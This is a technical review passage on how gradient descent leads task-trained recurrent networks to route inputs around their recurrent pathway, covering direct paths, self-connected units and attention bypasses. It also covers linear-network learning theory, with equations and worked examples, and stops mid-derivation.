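# Shortcut solutions in task-trained recurrent networks: how training routes inputs around the recurrent pathway

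## What does it mean for a network to skip its recurrent pathway?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial neural network whose hidden units feed back on one another, so its state at each step depends on earlier inputs. This feedback lets the network hold a memory or add up evidence over time, so neuroscientists use RNNs to model brain circuits. Some language models also contain recurrent parts that carry a running summary of the text. Most of these networks are task-trained, meaning that gradient descent changes their connection weights in small steps to reduce the error on a task until the outputs are good enough.

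The designer of a recurrent network usually expects the recurrent part, the *intended pathway*, to do the remembering or integrating. Training sometimes produces a *shortcut solution* instead, in which the input reaches the output along a direct or shorter path and the recurrent part does little. Such a network can still score perfectly on its task.

### The network and its training

In its simplest form an RNN obeys two equations:

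$$h_t = \phi(W_{rec}\, h_{t-1} + W_{in}\, u_t + b)$$

$$o_t = W_{out}\, h_t + W_{dir}\, u_t + c$$

$u_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the list of hidden activities and $o_t$ is the output. The function $\phi$ applies a nonlinearity to each unit's summed input, for instance by setting negative values to zero, and $b$ and $c$ are constants. The input weights $W_{in}$ connect the input to the hidden units, the recurrent weights $W_{rec}$ connect hidden units to one another, and the readout $W_{out}$ turns hidden activity into output. Each diagonal entry of $W_{rec}$ connects a unit to itself. The optional weights $W_{dir}$ connect the input directly to the output. Khona, Chandra and colleagues (2022) do not include them in *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints*, and neither do Soo, Goudar and Wang (2023) in *Training biologically plausible recurrent neural networks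 on cognitive tasks with long-term dependencies*.

Models built for comparison with the brain usually add a leak. Soo and colleagues start from

$$\tau \frac{dr}{dt} = -r + f(W_{rec}\, r + h_{ext} + b + \eta),$$

where $r$ is the vector of firing rates, $h_{ext}$ the external input and $\eta$ noise. The term $-r$ makes each unit's activity decay with time constant $\tau$ unless something sustains it. With their values, $\tau$ = 100 ms and a simulation step of 5 ms, a unit keeps 95% of its activity from one step to the next. After a second without support, less than one part in ten thousand is left. This is why designers of such models expect memory to live in the connections between units: activity has to reverberate through the population to outlast the leak.

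The usual training method is backpropagation through time. It runs the network forward through a whole trial and measures the error between the outputs and the targets. It then treats the time steps as layers of one deep network that share the same weights, and applies the chain rule from the last step back to the first. This gives the slope of the error with respect to each weight, which is used to change each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Unless the researcher adds another term, the error depends only on the outputs and targets, not on which weights produced the outputs.

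Researchers train networks on tasks that a few lines of code could do because they can then work out how the networks compute. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard reason for doing this, which is to arrive at a guess about the brain that experimenters can test. Researchers can inspect every weight and every activity in the model, which they can't do in any animal.

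### A cue reported now, or after a delay

In a very small example task, the network receives one of two cues at step 1, left or right, coded as $-1$ or $+1$, and zero input after that. It must output the cue at step 1 in the "now" version and at step $1+D$ in the "delay" version.

Kurtkaya and colleagues trained more than 35,000 RNNs on a fuller task of this kind, with a 30 ms cue, a delay of varying length and a 50 ms response window. They also tried a variant that required no memory, and the networks learned it with little or no trouble, almost regardless of trial length.

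The equations show what separates the two versions. Leave out $\phi$ and the constants, start from $h_0 = 0$, and the network unrolls to

$$o_t = W_{dir}\, u_t + \sum_{\ell=0}^{t-1} W_{out}\, W_{rec}^{\,\ell}\, W_{in}\, u_{t-\ell}.$$

The lag $\ell$ is the number of time steps between an input's arrival and the output it affects. Each term of the sum represents a family of paths, whose length we can count in hops, where one hop crosses one connection. Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026) count the same way in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*. In their count, an input that arrives two time steps before the output needs four hops: one into the hidden layer, two along recurrent connections and one out. In general, an input at lag $\ell$ needs $\ell + 2$ hops, of which $\ell$ are recurrent.

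For the report at step 1 the lag is zero and $W_{rec}$ drops out altogether. One could set every recurrent weight to zero and the output would not change. For the delayed report the only surviving term is the one with $\ell = D$, and $W_{rec}$ stands in it $D$ times. Putting $\phi$ back does not rescue a network without recurrent weights, since its hidden state at step $1+D$ is $\phi(b)$ whichever cue came. (In a leaky network a fading trace remains, which is of use only for delays not much longer than $\tau$.)

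### Four ways around the recurrent part

Shortcut solutions take four forms, and they differ in what a delay does to them.

| Form | What carries the cue | Report now | Report after $D$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-to-output weights | $W_{dir}$ | yes | no |
| Shared units, which receive input and feed the readout | $W_{in}$, then $W_{out}$ | yes | no, apart from the leak |
| Self-connected units that do not interact | the diagonal of $W_{rec}$ | yes | yes |
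| A parallel non-recurrent module | the module's own view of past inputs | yes | yes, within the module's reach |

Explicit input-to-output weights are the easiest shortcut to spot, because they appear as a separate arrow in any diagram of the network. They can provide only a weighted sum of the current input, which is enough for a task with a single cue but not for one such as "answer left if exactly one of two lamps is on".

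Even without weights that connect input straight to output, an RNN can have a direct path, meaning a route from input to output that uses none of the intended recurrent connections. In the standard equations, every hidden unit may both receive input and feed the readout, so a two-hop path runs through each unit that does both. This path is easy to overlook because it passes through the layer that the designer thinks of as recurrent. With $W_{rec}$ at zero, the RNN becomes an ordinary feedforward network with one hidden layer, which can approximate practically any function of the current input given enough units. One remedy is to use separate populations of units for input and output.

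Self-connected units are a harder case because they retain past inputs. Khona and colleagues call them autapses, after the biological term for a neuron's synapse onto itself. A linear unit with self-weight $w$ retains a fraction $w^D$ of a cue after $D$ steps without input. With $w = 0.9$ and $D = 20$, about 12% remains. With $w = 1$, the unit holds the cue indefinitely and adds each new input to it.

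Khona and colleagues trained a pool of such units, with no connections between them, on 20 cognitive tasks commonly used in neuroscience. The pool learned faster than a fully connected RNN and reached the same final performance. After training, its self-weights fell into two groups, one near 0 and one near 1. The researchers then tested how much the output depended on each group by switching off its units, a method called ablation. Removing the units with self-weights near 0 did not hurt performance. Removing those with self-weights near 1 reduced performance to chance on every task except two reaction-time tasks, in which the network answers at once and needs no memory. The same trained network therefore shows what happens in both the now and delay versions of the cue task, since a two-hop path is enough for the immediate answers but the other tasks need the self-connections.

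Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on what the designer expected of the recurrent part. A unit with a self-weight of 1 is good enough if any memory will do. But if the network is meant to model a memory that a population of neurons sustains together, a pool of such units avoids the problem, because no unit influences another. Soo and colleagues take the second view and call these solutions "semi-degenerate".

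The parallel module is found mainly in language models. A hybrid model combines a recurrent component with ordinary attention, a mechanism that looks up earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) directly. When the model has to report the cue, attention can reach back $D$ steps and copy it, so the recurrent state need not contain the cue at all. If attention covers only a window of recent tokens, this works as long as the delay is shorter than the window. Whether trained hybrids bypass their recurrent components in this way has to be tested experimentally.

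### Unintended features and unintended routes

The word "shortcut" already had an established meaning in machine learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a fully connected network is trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons are always in the other two corners. The network learns the positions, so it does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy falls to chance when position no longer predicts shape.

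The shortcut in that example relied on an unintended feature, location instead of shape, whereas a recurrent shortcut solution uses an unintended route. A network that reports the cue at step 1 through shared units relies on the intended feature, and its rule ("output the present cue") holds for every possible input, so no test set can make it fail. By the definition of Geirhos and colleagues, it has taken no shortcut. A network can also use the intended pathway but rely on an unintended feature. For example, if left cues were slightly brighter than right cues in training, the network could store brightness in a recurrent memory for the whole delay.

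The two kinds coincide when the short route gives correct answers only because of some regularity in the training trials. In a delay task, for example, the lamp that prompts the response might always light up on the same side as the earlier cue. A network can then read the lamp at lag zero, never store the cue, and still score perfectly as long as the two stay on the same side. An attention window longer than every training delay is a similar case, because it fails once a delay exceeds the window. Geirhos and colleagues recount an anecdote about rats in a maze that seemed to discriminate colours remarkably well, until the experimenters found that the animals were smelling the paint. The rats were using both a different feature and a different sense from the ones the experimenters meant to test.

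Behavioural tests can detect only some shortcuts. Changing the inputs can expose a shortcut that depends on the training data. But if a network bypasses its recurrent pathway and still gives the right answer on every input, researchers have to inspect the weights or disable parts of the network to find the shortcut.

### Shortcuts that replace steps with parallel work

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses "shortcut" in a third sense. It studies machines with a finite set of states, in which each new state depends on the previous state and the current input, $q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$. The simplest example is a parity counter, whose state is a single bit that flips with every 1 in the input. An RNN can follow such a machine step by step, with $T$ updates for $T$ inputs. A Transformer, the attention-based architecture behind most language models,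 has no recurrence and usually has far fewer layers than there are inputs.

Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if it reproduces all of a machine's states with a depth that grows more slowly than the sequence length $T$. For parity, one layer is enough, because attention can add up the ones and the stage after it can take the remainder on division by two. Liu and colleagues prove that a depth proportional to $\log T$ always suffices, and that for a large class of machines the depth need not grow with $T$. Ordinary training also produces such solutions. On each of 19 machines, with sequences of 100 inputs and at most 16 layers, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy.

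These Transformers have no recurrent pathway to skip. They shorten the algorithm instead, and Liu and colleagues insist that the result is a valid way to carry out a recurrent computation. In practice, though, it is brittle. Their parity networks lost accuracy on longer sequences and on sequences with unusual numbers of ones, while an LSTM (a type of RNN with gates that protect its memory) stayed perfectly accurate. They favour the explanation that the Transformer computes parity by first counting the ones, and that it saw few examples of the rarer counts in training. Because it fails on these sequences, the computational shortcut is also a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues.

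A more recent paper, *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026), applies the computational sense to sequences in which each value follows from the previous $k$ values. A shortcut there is a different formula for the same sequence that reaches further back but combines fewer values. In the Fibonacci sequence modulo 2, for example, each term is the sum of the two before it but also equals the term three places back, so a network can copy one old value instead of adding two recent ones. This shortcut can't be used for the first prediction, when only two terms exist. The paper uses "delay" for the number of early predictions that a shortcut can't be used for, which is different from the delay in the cue task. When the delay was large (9 or 13 in the experiments), the Transformers tended to learn the original recurrence without a shortcut phase.

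In a hybrid model, both senses of "shortcut" can apply. If the attention layers compute in parallel what the designer wanted the recurrent component to compute in steps, the model has shortened the algorithm and bypassed the recurrent pathway.

### Why a correct output settles so little

Even among networks that do use their recurrent connections, different mechanisms can produce the same output. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 400 networks on each of three timing and memory tasks. One task was to compare two pulses separated by a delay. Some networks held the size of the first pulse as a nearly motionless state, others as a repeating cycle of activity, and both kinds performed well on the training trials. They behaved differently only when the researchers tried larger pulses and longer delays.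 Kurtkaya and colleagues likewise found two memory mechanisms that look alike within a trial and diverge after it ends.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to search deliberately for varied solutions, by penalising a new network whenever a linear formula can predict its activity from that of networks trained earlier. Networks trained this way solved classic neuroscience tasks without the fixed points that researchers have come to expect.

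An earlier study that Turner and colleagues discuss trained thousands of RNNs and found that the underlying computation was largely the same across architectures. They attribute the difference from their own results to the choice of tasks and their use of unfamiliar inputs, which seems plausible. But even if networks share a computation, that doesn't settle whether they use the recurrent pathway, because they may all take a two-hop path if the task leaves one open.

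Hidden activity can be as misleading as output about whether a network uses its recurrent pathway. In the now version of the cue task, an analyst could decode the cue from the hidden units without error even though every recurrent weight was zero. Earlier work had measured how strongly each unit of a multi-task RNN varied during each task, and had found clusters of units that looked like specialised modules. Khona and colleagues found 12 such clusters in the pool of unconnected autapses, which had no connections between units to form modules. They traced the clusters to the input weights, which carried similar instruction signals from related tasks to the same units.

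A network that passes the delay version of the task using autapses (connections from a unit to itself) poses a problem for neuroscience. Its units stay active from the cue to the response, and neuroscientists have long linked such persistent activity with short-term memory in animals, so the network might well match recorded neurons. But the hypothesis under study is usually that neurons with leaky membranes sustain the memory by exciting one another, and in this network each unit sustains itself through a single weight close to 1.

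## Why does gradient descent favour the shorter path?

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. On a path with several connections, that effect is proportional to the product of the other weights on the path. Networks usually start training with small weights, so this product is small at first and the long path learns slowly. A weight that connects the input directly to the output isn't scaled down in this way, so it can remove most of the error before the longer path has changed much. Once the error is gone, the longer path stops learning.

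The strength of this preference depends on the starting weights, the size of the training steps and whether the paths share connections.

### A network with three weights

The smallest network that shows the effect has one input, one hidden unit and one output. A direct weight $d$ connects the input to the output in one hop. A second path goes through the hidden unit in two hops, with weights $a$ and $b$. All units are linear, so an input of 1 produces the output $d + ab$. The target is also 1, and every combination with $d + ab = 1$ solves the task perfectly. (The figures for this example come from solving its equations directly, not from a published study.)

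Let $\varepsilon = 1 - d - ab$ be the remaining error, and let training minimise $\varepsilon^2/2$. Theorists usually study *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With a dot for the rate of change during training, it gives

$$\dot d = \varepsilon, \qquad \dot a = b\,\varepsilon, \qquad \dot b = a\,\varepsilon.$$

Suppose $d$ starts at 0 and both $a$ and $b$ start at $a_0$. Then $a$ and $b$ stay equal, so $\dot a = a\,\varepsilon$. Dividing this by $\dot d = \varepsilon$ removes both the error and the training time and leaves $da/dd = a$, which means that $a = a_0 \exp(d)$. Training stops when the error reaches zero, at the point where

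$$d + a_0^2 \exp(2d) = 1.$$

If the longer path has three weights instead of two, the same steps give $a = a_0/(1 - a_0 d)$, and training stops where $d + a^3 = 1$.

| Longer path | Its starting weights | Final share of the direct path | Final share of the longer path |
|---|---|---|---|
| two hops | 0.1 | 93.5% | 6.5% |
| two hops | 0.5 | 42% | 58% |
| three hops | 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| three hops | 0.5 | 62% | 38% |

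The starting weights matter as much as the number of hops. With two hops, the two paths end up with equal shares of the output if $a$ and $b$ start at about 0.43. If they start lower, the direct path ends up with most of the output, and if they start higher, the longer path does.

Each path could learn the task alone. Starting from $d = 0$, the direct path would get halfway to the target in 0.7 units of training time. Starting from weights of 0.1, the two-hop path would take 2.3 units and the three-hop path 9.1. When the paths train together, gradient descent favours the direct path only because it learns the task faster.

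More training does not correct the split, because all three slopes have $\varepsilon$ as a factor and so reach zero when the error does. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, slightly increases the bias towards the direct path. The penalty is $d^2 = 1$ when the direct path carries the whole signal, but $a^2 + b^2 = 2$ when the two-hop path does.

### Networks with many paths

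The three-weight example belongs to a well-developed theory of deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinearity. Such a network can compute only what a single layer could, but its learning dynamics are nonlinear. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) describes long plateaus followed by rapid drops in the error, a pattern that also appears in simulations of nonlinear networks. The two-hop path above follows this pattern when it learns alone. It hardly improves at first because each of its weights grows slowly while the other is small.

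Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, extended this theory to networks in which signals can take many routes. Their networks are linear except for switches, set in advance for each input, that turn units and connections on or off. They assume gradient flow, squared error, data whose correlations have the same underlying patterns on every route, and starting weights that are aligned with those patterns. The learning problem then breaks up into separate features, and the strength $B_e$ of connection $e$ for one feature follows

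$$\tau\, \dot B_e = \sum_{p \ni e} B_{p \setminus e} \Big[ S(p) - \sum_{j} B_j\, D(j,p) \Big].$$

The outer sum runs over all paths $p$ that cross connection $e$. The bracket is the part of the target that the network has yet to learn. Its first term, $S(p)$, is the correlation between input and target along the path. The second term subtracts what all the paths to the same output already contribute, with $D(j,p)$ measuring how strongly the inputs of two paths are correlated. The factor in front of the bracket, $B_{p \setminus e}$, is the product of the strengths of all the other connections on the path.

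Short paths learn faster because of that product. For a one-hop path, the product is empty and equals 1. For a path of $k$ hops, it has $k-1$ factors, so if each factor is 0.1, a four-hop path initially learns a thousand times more slowly than a one-hop path. This is an inference from the equation. The results that Saxe and colleagues work out concern a different advantage, which belongs to connections that many paths share.

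A connection's gradient is a sum over the paths that run through it, so a connection on many paths learns faster. Saxe and colleagues illustrate this with a network that must carry information from any of $M$ input groups to any of $M$ output groups. It can use a separate route for each pair or send everything through a shared hidden layer. Both solutions can bring the training error to zero, but the shared layer learns faster because every pair contributes to its gradient. With ten groups on each side, the shared solution reliably dominated once training covered about 40% of the pairs, and the network could then handle pairs it had never seen.

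A recurrent pathway's long paths are a disadvantage in training, but it may have the advantage that the same recurrent weights serve many inputs, outputs and time steps.

Saxe and colleagues also varied the size of the starting weights. The networks learned the training pairs at every starting scale, but those with large starting weights did not form a shared representation and failed on new pairs. Theorists call this the *lazy regime*, because the random features present at the start are already sufficient to solve the task and training hardly changes them. In the *rich regime*, small starting weights let training build new features. Larger starting weights would help the longer path in the three-weight example, but in a bigger network they may leave that path's features random and so produce a solution that generalises poorly.

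*Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) studies parallel pathways that feed the same output. It assumes linearity, small gradient steps, uncorrelated inputs and very wide hidden layers. For each feature, the theory reduces to a few equations in which the pathways compete to fit the same part of the target. A pathway that starts slightly ahead leaves less error for the others to reduce, and depth amplifies the lead.

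The simulations used two pathways of equal depth with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. When each pathway had two layers of weights, they shared the features roughly evenly. The split was already uneven at three and four layers. At seven layers, each of the strongest features was carried almost entirely by one pathway, and which pathway that was varied with the random starting weights. The same general trend appeared with two common nonlinearities. In the limit of infinite width, by contrast, the random differences at the start vanish and equal pathways share every feature equally.

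This shows that a small early lead can decide where a computation ends up, but not that a shorter pathway beats a longer one. Shi and colleagues' equations allow unequal depths, but they rescale the weights so that every hidden layer starts with strength 1, which removes the disadvantage that small weights give a long path.

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) describes a two-pathway model in which a temporary deficit in one pathway early in training led the other to learn more of the feature. The effect grew as depth increased from 2 to 13. A longer path with small weights has a similar deficit without any intervention, because its gradients are small while most of the error remains to be reduced.

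### Large training steps move some of the signal back

Real training takes steps of finite size, which can change the solution a network reaches. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, show that large steps can spread a signal over several pathways where gradient flow would concentrate it in one.

The argument depends on *sharpness*, the curvature of the error around a solution in the direction where it curves most. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature $\lambda$, a training step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther from it than it started, so training with large steps cannot settle at sharp solutions.

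For $H$ separate pathways, each with $L$ layers of weights, Kim and Lee derive the sharpness

$$\lambda = L \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sigma_h^{\,2 - 2/L},$$

where $\sigma_h$ is the part of the feature that pathway $h$ carries. They assume that the layers within a pathway have equal strength. If $L$ is greater than 2, the sum is smallest when all pathways carry equal parts. With two 20-layer pathways and a feature of strength 1, sharpness is 20 if one pathway carries everything and about 10.7 if they share it. A step size of 0.15 is too large for the single-pathway solution, whose limit is 0.1, but small enough for the shared one, whose limit is about 0.19.

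Training with such a step size goes through two phases. Early on, the solution is flat, so training resembles gradient flow and one pathway becomes stronger than the other. As that pathway nears the target, sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$ and the error starts to oscillate. The oscillations gradually shift signal from the strong pathway to the weak one until the solution is flat enough for training to settle. Kim and Lee observed the same change in a small nonlinear network with two three-layer pathways.

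They also analysed pathways of unequal depth, for which the formula becomes

$$\lambda = \sum_{h=1}^{H} L_h\, \sigma_h^{\,2 - 2/L_h}.$$

In simulations with depths between 3 and 7, the shallower pathway carried most of the signal early on, and large steps then shifted some of it to the deeper one. Kim and Lee say that large steps override the preference for shallow pathways, but this seems too strong. For a feature of strength 1 and pathways of three and seven layers, numerically minimising the sharpness formula leaves about 81% of the signal in the three-layer pathway and lowers sharpness only from 3 to about 2.7.

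One of their explanations, that a solution concentrated in a shallow pathway is sharper than one concentrated in a deep pathway, also conflicts with the formula. At strength 1, a three-layer pathway carrying the whole signal has sharpness 3, while a seven-layer one has sharpness 7. The three-layer solution is sharper only when the feature's strength is below about 0.11. Moving a little signal into the deeper pathway still lowers the sharpness at strength 1, but this is because a deep pathway adds almost no curvature when it carries very little signal.

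For recurrent shortcuts, the important case is a pathway with a single weight matrix, which Kim and Lee do not discuss. Setting $L_h = 1$ turns the exponent into zero, so that pathway adds exactly 1 to the sharpness however much it carries. In the three-weight example, the formula gives

$$\lambda = 1 + 2ab.$$

Sharpness is 1 if the direct path carries all the signal and 3 if the two-hop path does, so the flattest solution is the one in which the longer path carries nothing. This suggests that large steps should not remove a truly direct connection, and that if they move any signal, they should move it towards the direct path.

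Raising the learning rate is hardly more useful when the short path has two hops, as when hidden units both receive the input and feed the readout. If a separate three-hop path competes with it, the formula gives $2\sigma_2 + 3\sigma_3^{4/3}$, which is smallest when the three-hop path carries one eighth of the signal. Sharpness then falls only from 2 to 1.94, so the step size would have to lie between 1.00 and 1.03 to make the pure two-hop solution unstable while keeping the mixed one stable. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that the paths have separate weights, whereas paths in an RNN usually share their input and readout weights. It does suggest that raising the learning rate is a poor way to stop a recurrent network from relying on a short path.

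### From layers to time steps

Each time step of lag adds another pass through the recurrent weights, so a longer lag puts a path at a disadvantage much as greater depth does. The short path has less of an advantage, though, when it runs through the hidden units.

Suppose a cue stays on for two steps, and a network with one linear hidden unit has to report it at the second step. The output can use the current cue (lag 0) or the cue from one step earlier (lag 1), but only the lag-1 route needs the recurrent weight $w$. If the input and readout weights start at 0.1 and $w$ starts at 0, solving the gradient-flow equations shows that the lag-1 route supplies about 24% of the output at the end of training. Adding a direct weight from input to output, also starting at 0, cuts that share to about 0.2%. The direct weight supplies 93%, and the hidden unit supplies nearly all of the rest at lag 0.

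The difference comes from the shared weights. Without the direct weight, the lag-0 route uses the same input and readout weights as the lag-1 route. Training the lag-0 route makes these weights grow, which increases the slope for $w$. The direct weight removes the error without strengthening anything the recurrent route could use. In this small model, explicit input-to-output weights are a much more serious shortcut than units that receive input and also feed the readout.

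Proca, Dominé and colleagues (2025), in *Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks*, give the theory for longer sequences. Their linear RNN receives $T$ inputs and produces one output at the end. They assume that inputs at different times are uncorrelated, that the patterns linking inputs to the target stay the same while their strengths vary over time, and that the weights start aligned with those patterns. Each pattern then has its own error, which, leaving out a constant factor for the learning rate, is

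$$E = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{\ell=0}^{T-1} \left( s_\ell - g\, w^{\ell} \right)^2.$$

Here $s_\ell$ is the correlation between the target and the input at lag $\ell$, $w$ is the recurrent weight, and $g$ is the product of the input and readout weights. Training has to match all these correlations with only two numbers, an overall gain $g$ and a factor $w$ that is applied once for each step back in time.

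The recurrent weight changes at the rate

$$\dot w = \sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1} \ell\, g\, w^{\ell-1} \left( s_\ell - g\, w^{\ell} \right).$$

The factor $\ell$ counts how many times a path crosses the recurrent weight, and each crossing adds to that weight's gradient. But $w^{\ell-1}$ shrinks exponentially with $\ell$ if $w$ is below 1. At $w = 0.1$ and a lag of 5, the two factors multiply to 0.0005, and the path has almost no influence on learning. At $w = 0.9$ and a lag of 20, they multiply to 2.7. The starting size of the recurrent weights can therefore determine whether an old input contributes much to training.

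This shrinking is called the *vanishing gradient* problem. When $w$ is above 1, the slopes instead grow until training becomes unstable. Connections that skip several time steps reduce the problem by shortening the path.

Vanishing gradients also make recent inputs easier to learn from. Proca and colleagues showed this by training a network on two tasks. The first required a gain of 1.1 and a recurrent weight of 0.5, so the latest inputs mattered most. The second swapped these values, so the earliest inputs mattered most. The network learned the first task faster. It had no direct path in either task, so the preference for recent inputs comes from the recurrent weights.

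Recurrent weights have a further handicap when all weights start small. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, study a continuous-time RNN that has to hold a fading sum of its inputs. Leaving out the terms for noise and weight penalties, their equations for early training are

$$\dot W_{in} \approx k\, W_{out}^{\top}, \qquad \dot W_{out}^{\top} \approx k\, W_{in}, \qquad \dot W_{rec} \approx k^2\, W_{out}^{\top} W_{in}^{\top}.$$

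The constant $k$ depends on the leak and on how quickly the target memory fades. The input weights grow at a rate proportional to the readout weights, and vice versa, but the recurrent weights grow at a rate proportional to the product of the two. With $k = 1$ and weights of about 0.01, the input and readout weights change at a rate of about 0.01 and the recurrent weights at about 0.0001. The recurrent weights start slowly even in a task that needs memory. If a direct path can solve the task, training may remove the error before the recurrent weights change appreciably.

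Training does learn the recurrent route when no other route can solve the task. Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, show how this happens when the recurrent weights start small. Training mainly changes one eigenvalue of the recurrent matrix, which is the factor by which the matrix multiplies one pattern of activity. That eigenvalue moves away from the others until the pattern lasts as long as the task requires. Vastola and Rajan describe the same process in two phases, in which the weights first align with one pattern and the recurrent weights then adjust how long it lasts.

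When Vastola and Rajan add noise to the hidden units, training favours patterns of activity along which there is less noise. If the noise is strong enough and a penalty keeps the weights from growing, the best solution is a trivial one that does not perform the task. Noise could thus make a trained network less likely to rely on its recurrent memory, even without a shortcut. Their network has no direct path, so they could not test how noise affects the competition between direct and recurrent paths.

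### When a memory is worth its cost

A trained RNN might leave its recurrent weights near zero for reasons other than speed. Proca and colleagues also study tasks in which ignoring the past gives the lowest error.

In the clearest example, the target correlates only with the first input, with strength $\beta$, and the last, with strength $\kappa$. The network needs no memory to use the last input, but to use the first it has to hold it for $T-1$ steps. The recurrent weight that holds the first input also preserves every irrelevant input in between. No setting of $g$ and $w$ brings the error to zero.

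Proca and colleagues found that when $\beta/\kappa$ was small, training drove the recurrent weight close to zero and devoted the gain to the last input. As the ratio rose, the recurrent weight jumped to a substantial value and the gain fell. They show that this change is abrupt for sequences of more than three inputs. They estimate that it occurs near a ratio of 1, but they derived this approximation by considering large recurrent weights. Recurrent weights above 1 amplify activity at every step.

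The price of memory is higher if the network has to remain stable. Compare a network that ignores the past ($w = 0$) with one that preserves it perfectly ($w = 1$). Leaving out the factor of one half, the best error is $\beta^2$ for the first and $\beta^2 + \kappa^2 - (\beta+\kappa)^2/T$ for the second. Perfect memory is better only if

$$\frac{\beta}{\kappa} > \sqrt{T} - 1.$$

The first input has to correlate with the target more strongly than the last when there are four inputs, and nine times as strongly when there are 100. This comparison follows from the error formula but is not in the paper.

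A larger network can avoid part of this conflict because different jobs can be split between units. This happened in the pool of self-connected units that Khona and colleagues trained. The theory allows only one recurrent weight for each pattern, so it probably overstates how often a large network has to trade off the present against the past.

Proca and colleagues also tested their theory on tasks in which every input matters. They trained networks from small random weights to output either the sum or the mean of a noisy sequence, without assuming that the weights were aligned or the inputs uncorrelated. In both tasks the recurrent strengths approached 1, the value needed to keep every past input. So despite the preference for recent inputs, an RNN can still learn to integrate when the target depends equally on every input.

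### What the linear theory leaves out

The most important omission from these theories may be the choice of training algorithm. They all analyse plain gradient descent, but many networks are trained with Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of its slope. A weight with small slopes can then move about as fast as one with large slopes.

Suppose, as an idealisation of Adam, that every weight in the three-weight example moves at the same speed in the direction that reduces the error. If the weights on the longer path start at 0.1, the direct path ends with 56% of the output and the two-hop path with 44%. If the longer path has three hops instead, it gets 38%, compared with 0.1% under gradient flow. Adam does not behave exactly like this, particularly near the end of training, but the calculation suggests that the extreme splits in the table depend heavily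 on the training algorithm. It is therefore worth checking how a particular RNN was trained before applying the theory to it.

Direct input-to-output weights can supply the entire answer in a linear task, but in a nonlinear task they leave some error. That error trains the hidden units, which gives a longer path more time to learn. A two-hop path through the hidden units can be nonlinear, so it does not necessarily leave this error.

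Some evidence suggests that results from linear networks carry over to nonlinear ones. Saxe and colleagues found that a linear network with suitable switches learned in much the same way as an ordinary nonlinear network that started from small weights, when the task was to answer yes if exactly one of two inputs was on. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) applies the same reduction to networks of ReLU units, which output zero when their summed input is negative. These networks are feedforward, however. Nonlinear RNNs can settle into cycles or into one of several separate stable states, which linear networks cannot do, and they show their own bias towards simple solutions.

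The assumption of uncorrelated inputs excludes an important kind of shortcut. When a cue stays on until the response, the present input contains everything the network needs, so the network can ignore the past. If inputs at different times are independent, a network that ignores the past always loses information. The two-step example above covers the persistent cue only over two steps, and the longer-sequence theory of Proca and colleagues does not cover it.

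Most of this theory also concerns *open-loop* training, in which the network's outputs do not affect its later inputs. In a closed loop, they do, as when an animal turns its head and changes what it sees next. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, trained otherwise identical linear RNNs in open and closed loops and found markedly different learning trajectories. A network in a closed loop can also retain information about the past outside its recurrent weights, by sending it out as an action and receiving it back as an input.

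## What do recurrent networks trained on laboratory tasks do when a shorter path is open?

Khona and colleagues trained networks to find out whether sparse, brain-like wiring helps a network learn many tasks at once. The sparsest network they tried, a pool of self-connected units, learned 20 cognitive tasks. Because of this result, Soo and colleagues gave their own networks separate input and output units.

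### Twenty tasks without connections between units

Khona and colleagues placed units on a two-dimensional sheet and allowed connections only between units within a distance $d$ of each other. At $d = 0$, only self-connections remained. Each network learned the same 20 tasks simultaneously. It received directions, coded as bumps of activity on two rings of input units, along with a signal that identified the task and another that dropped when it was time to respond. It responded with a direction on a ring of output units. In the simplest tasks, the correct response was the direction of the stimulus or its opposite. Other tasks involved comparing two stimuli or waiting through a delay.

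Like the pool, the sparse networks at every other value of $d$ learned faster than fully connected ones, both when the networks had equal numbers of units and when they had similar numbers of weights. In one comparison with similar numbers of weights, the pool had 625 units and about 44,000 trainable parameters, while the fully connected network had 196 units and about 52,000. Only 625 of the pool's parameters, less than 1.5%, were recurrent weights. The pool learned faster still when Khona and colleagues held those weights fixed. The self-connections still stored inputs, but training only had to determine what to write into the units and how to read it out. The two simplest tasks did not require storage, because summing each input's contribution to the hidden units gave the right response without any dynamics.

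Some linear algebra helps to explain why self-connections go so far. Suppose the network is linear and its recurrent matrix can be written as $W_{rec} = V \Lambda V^{-1}$, where $\Lambda$ has entries only on its diagonal. The variables $x_t = V^{-1} h_t$ then obey

$$x_t = \Lambda\, x_{t-1} + V^{-1} W_{in}\, u_t, \qquad o_t = W_{out} V\, x_t.$$

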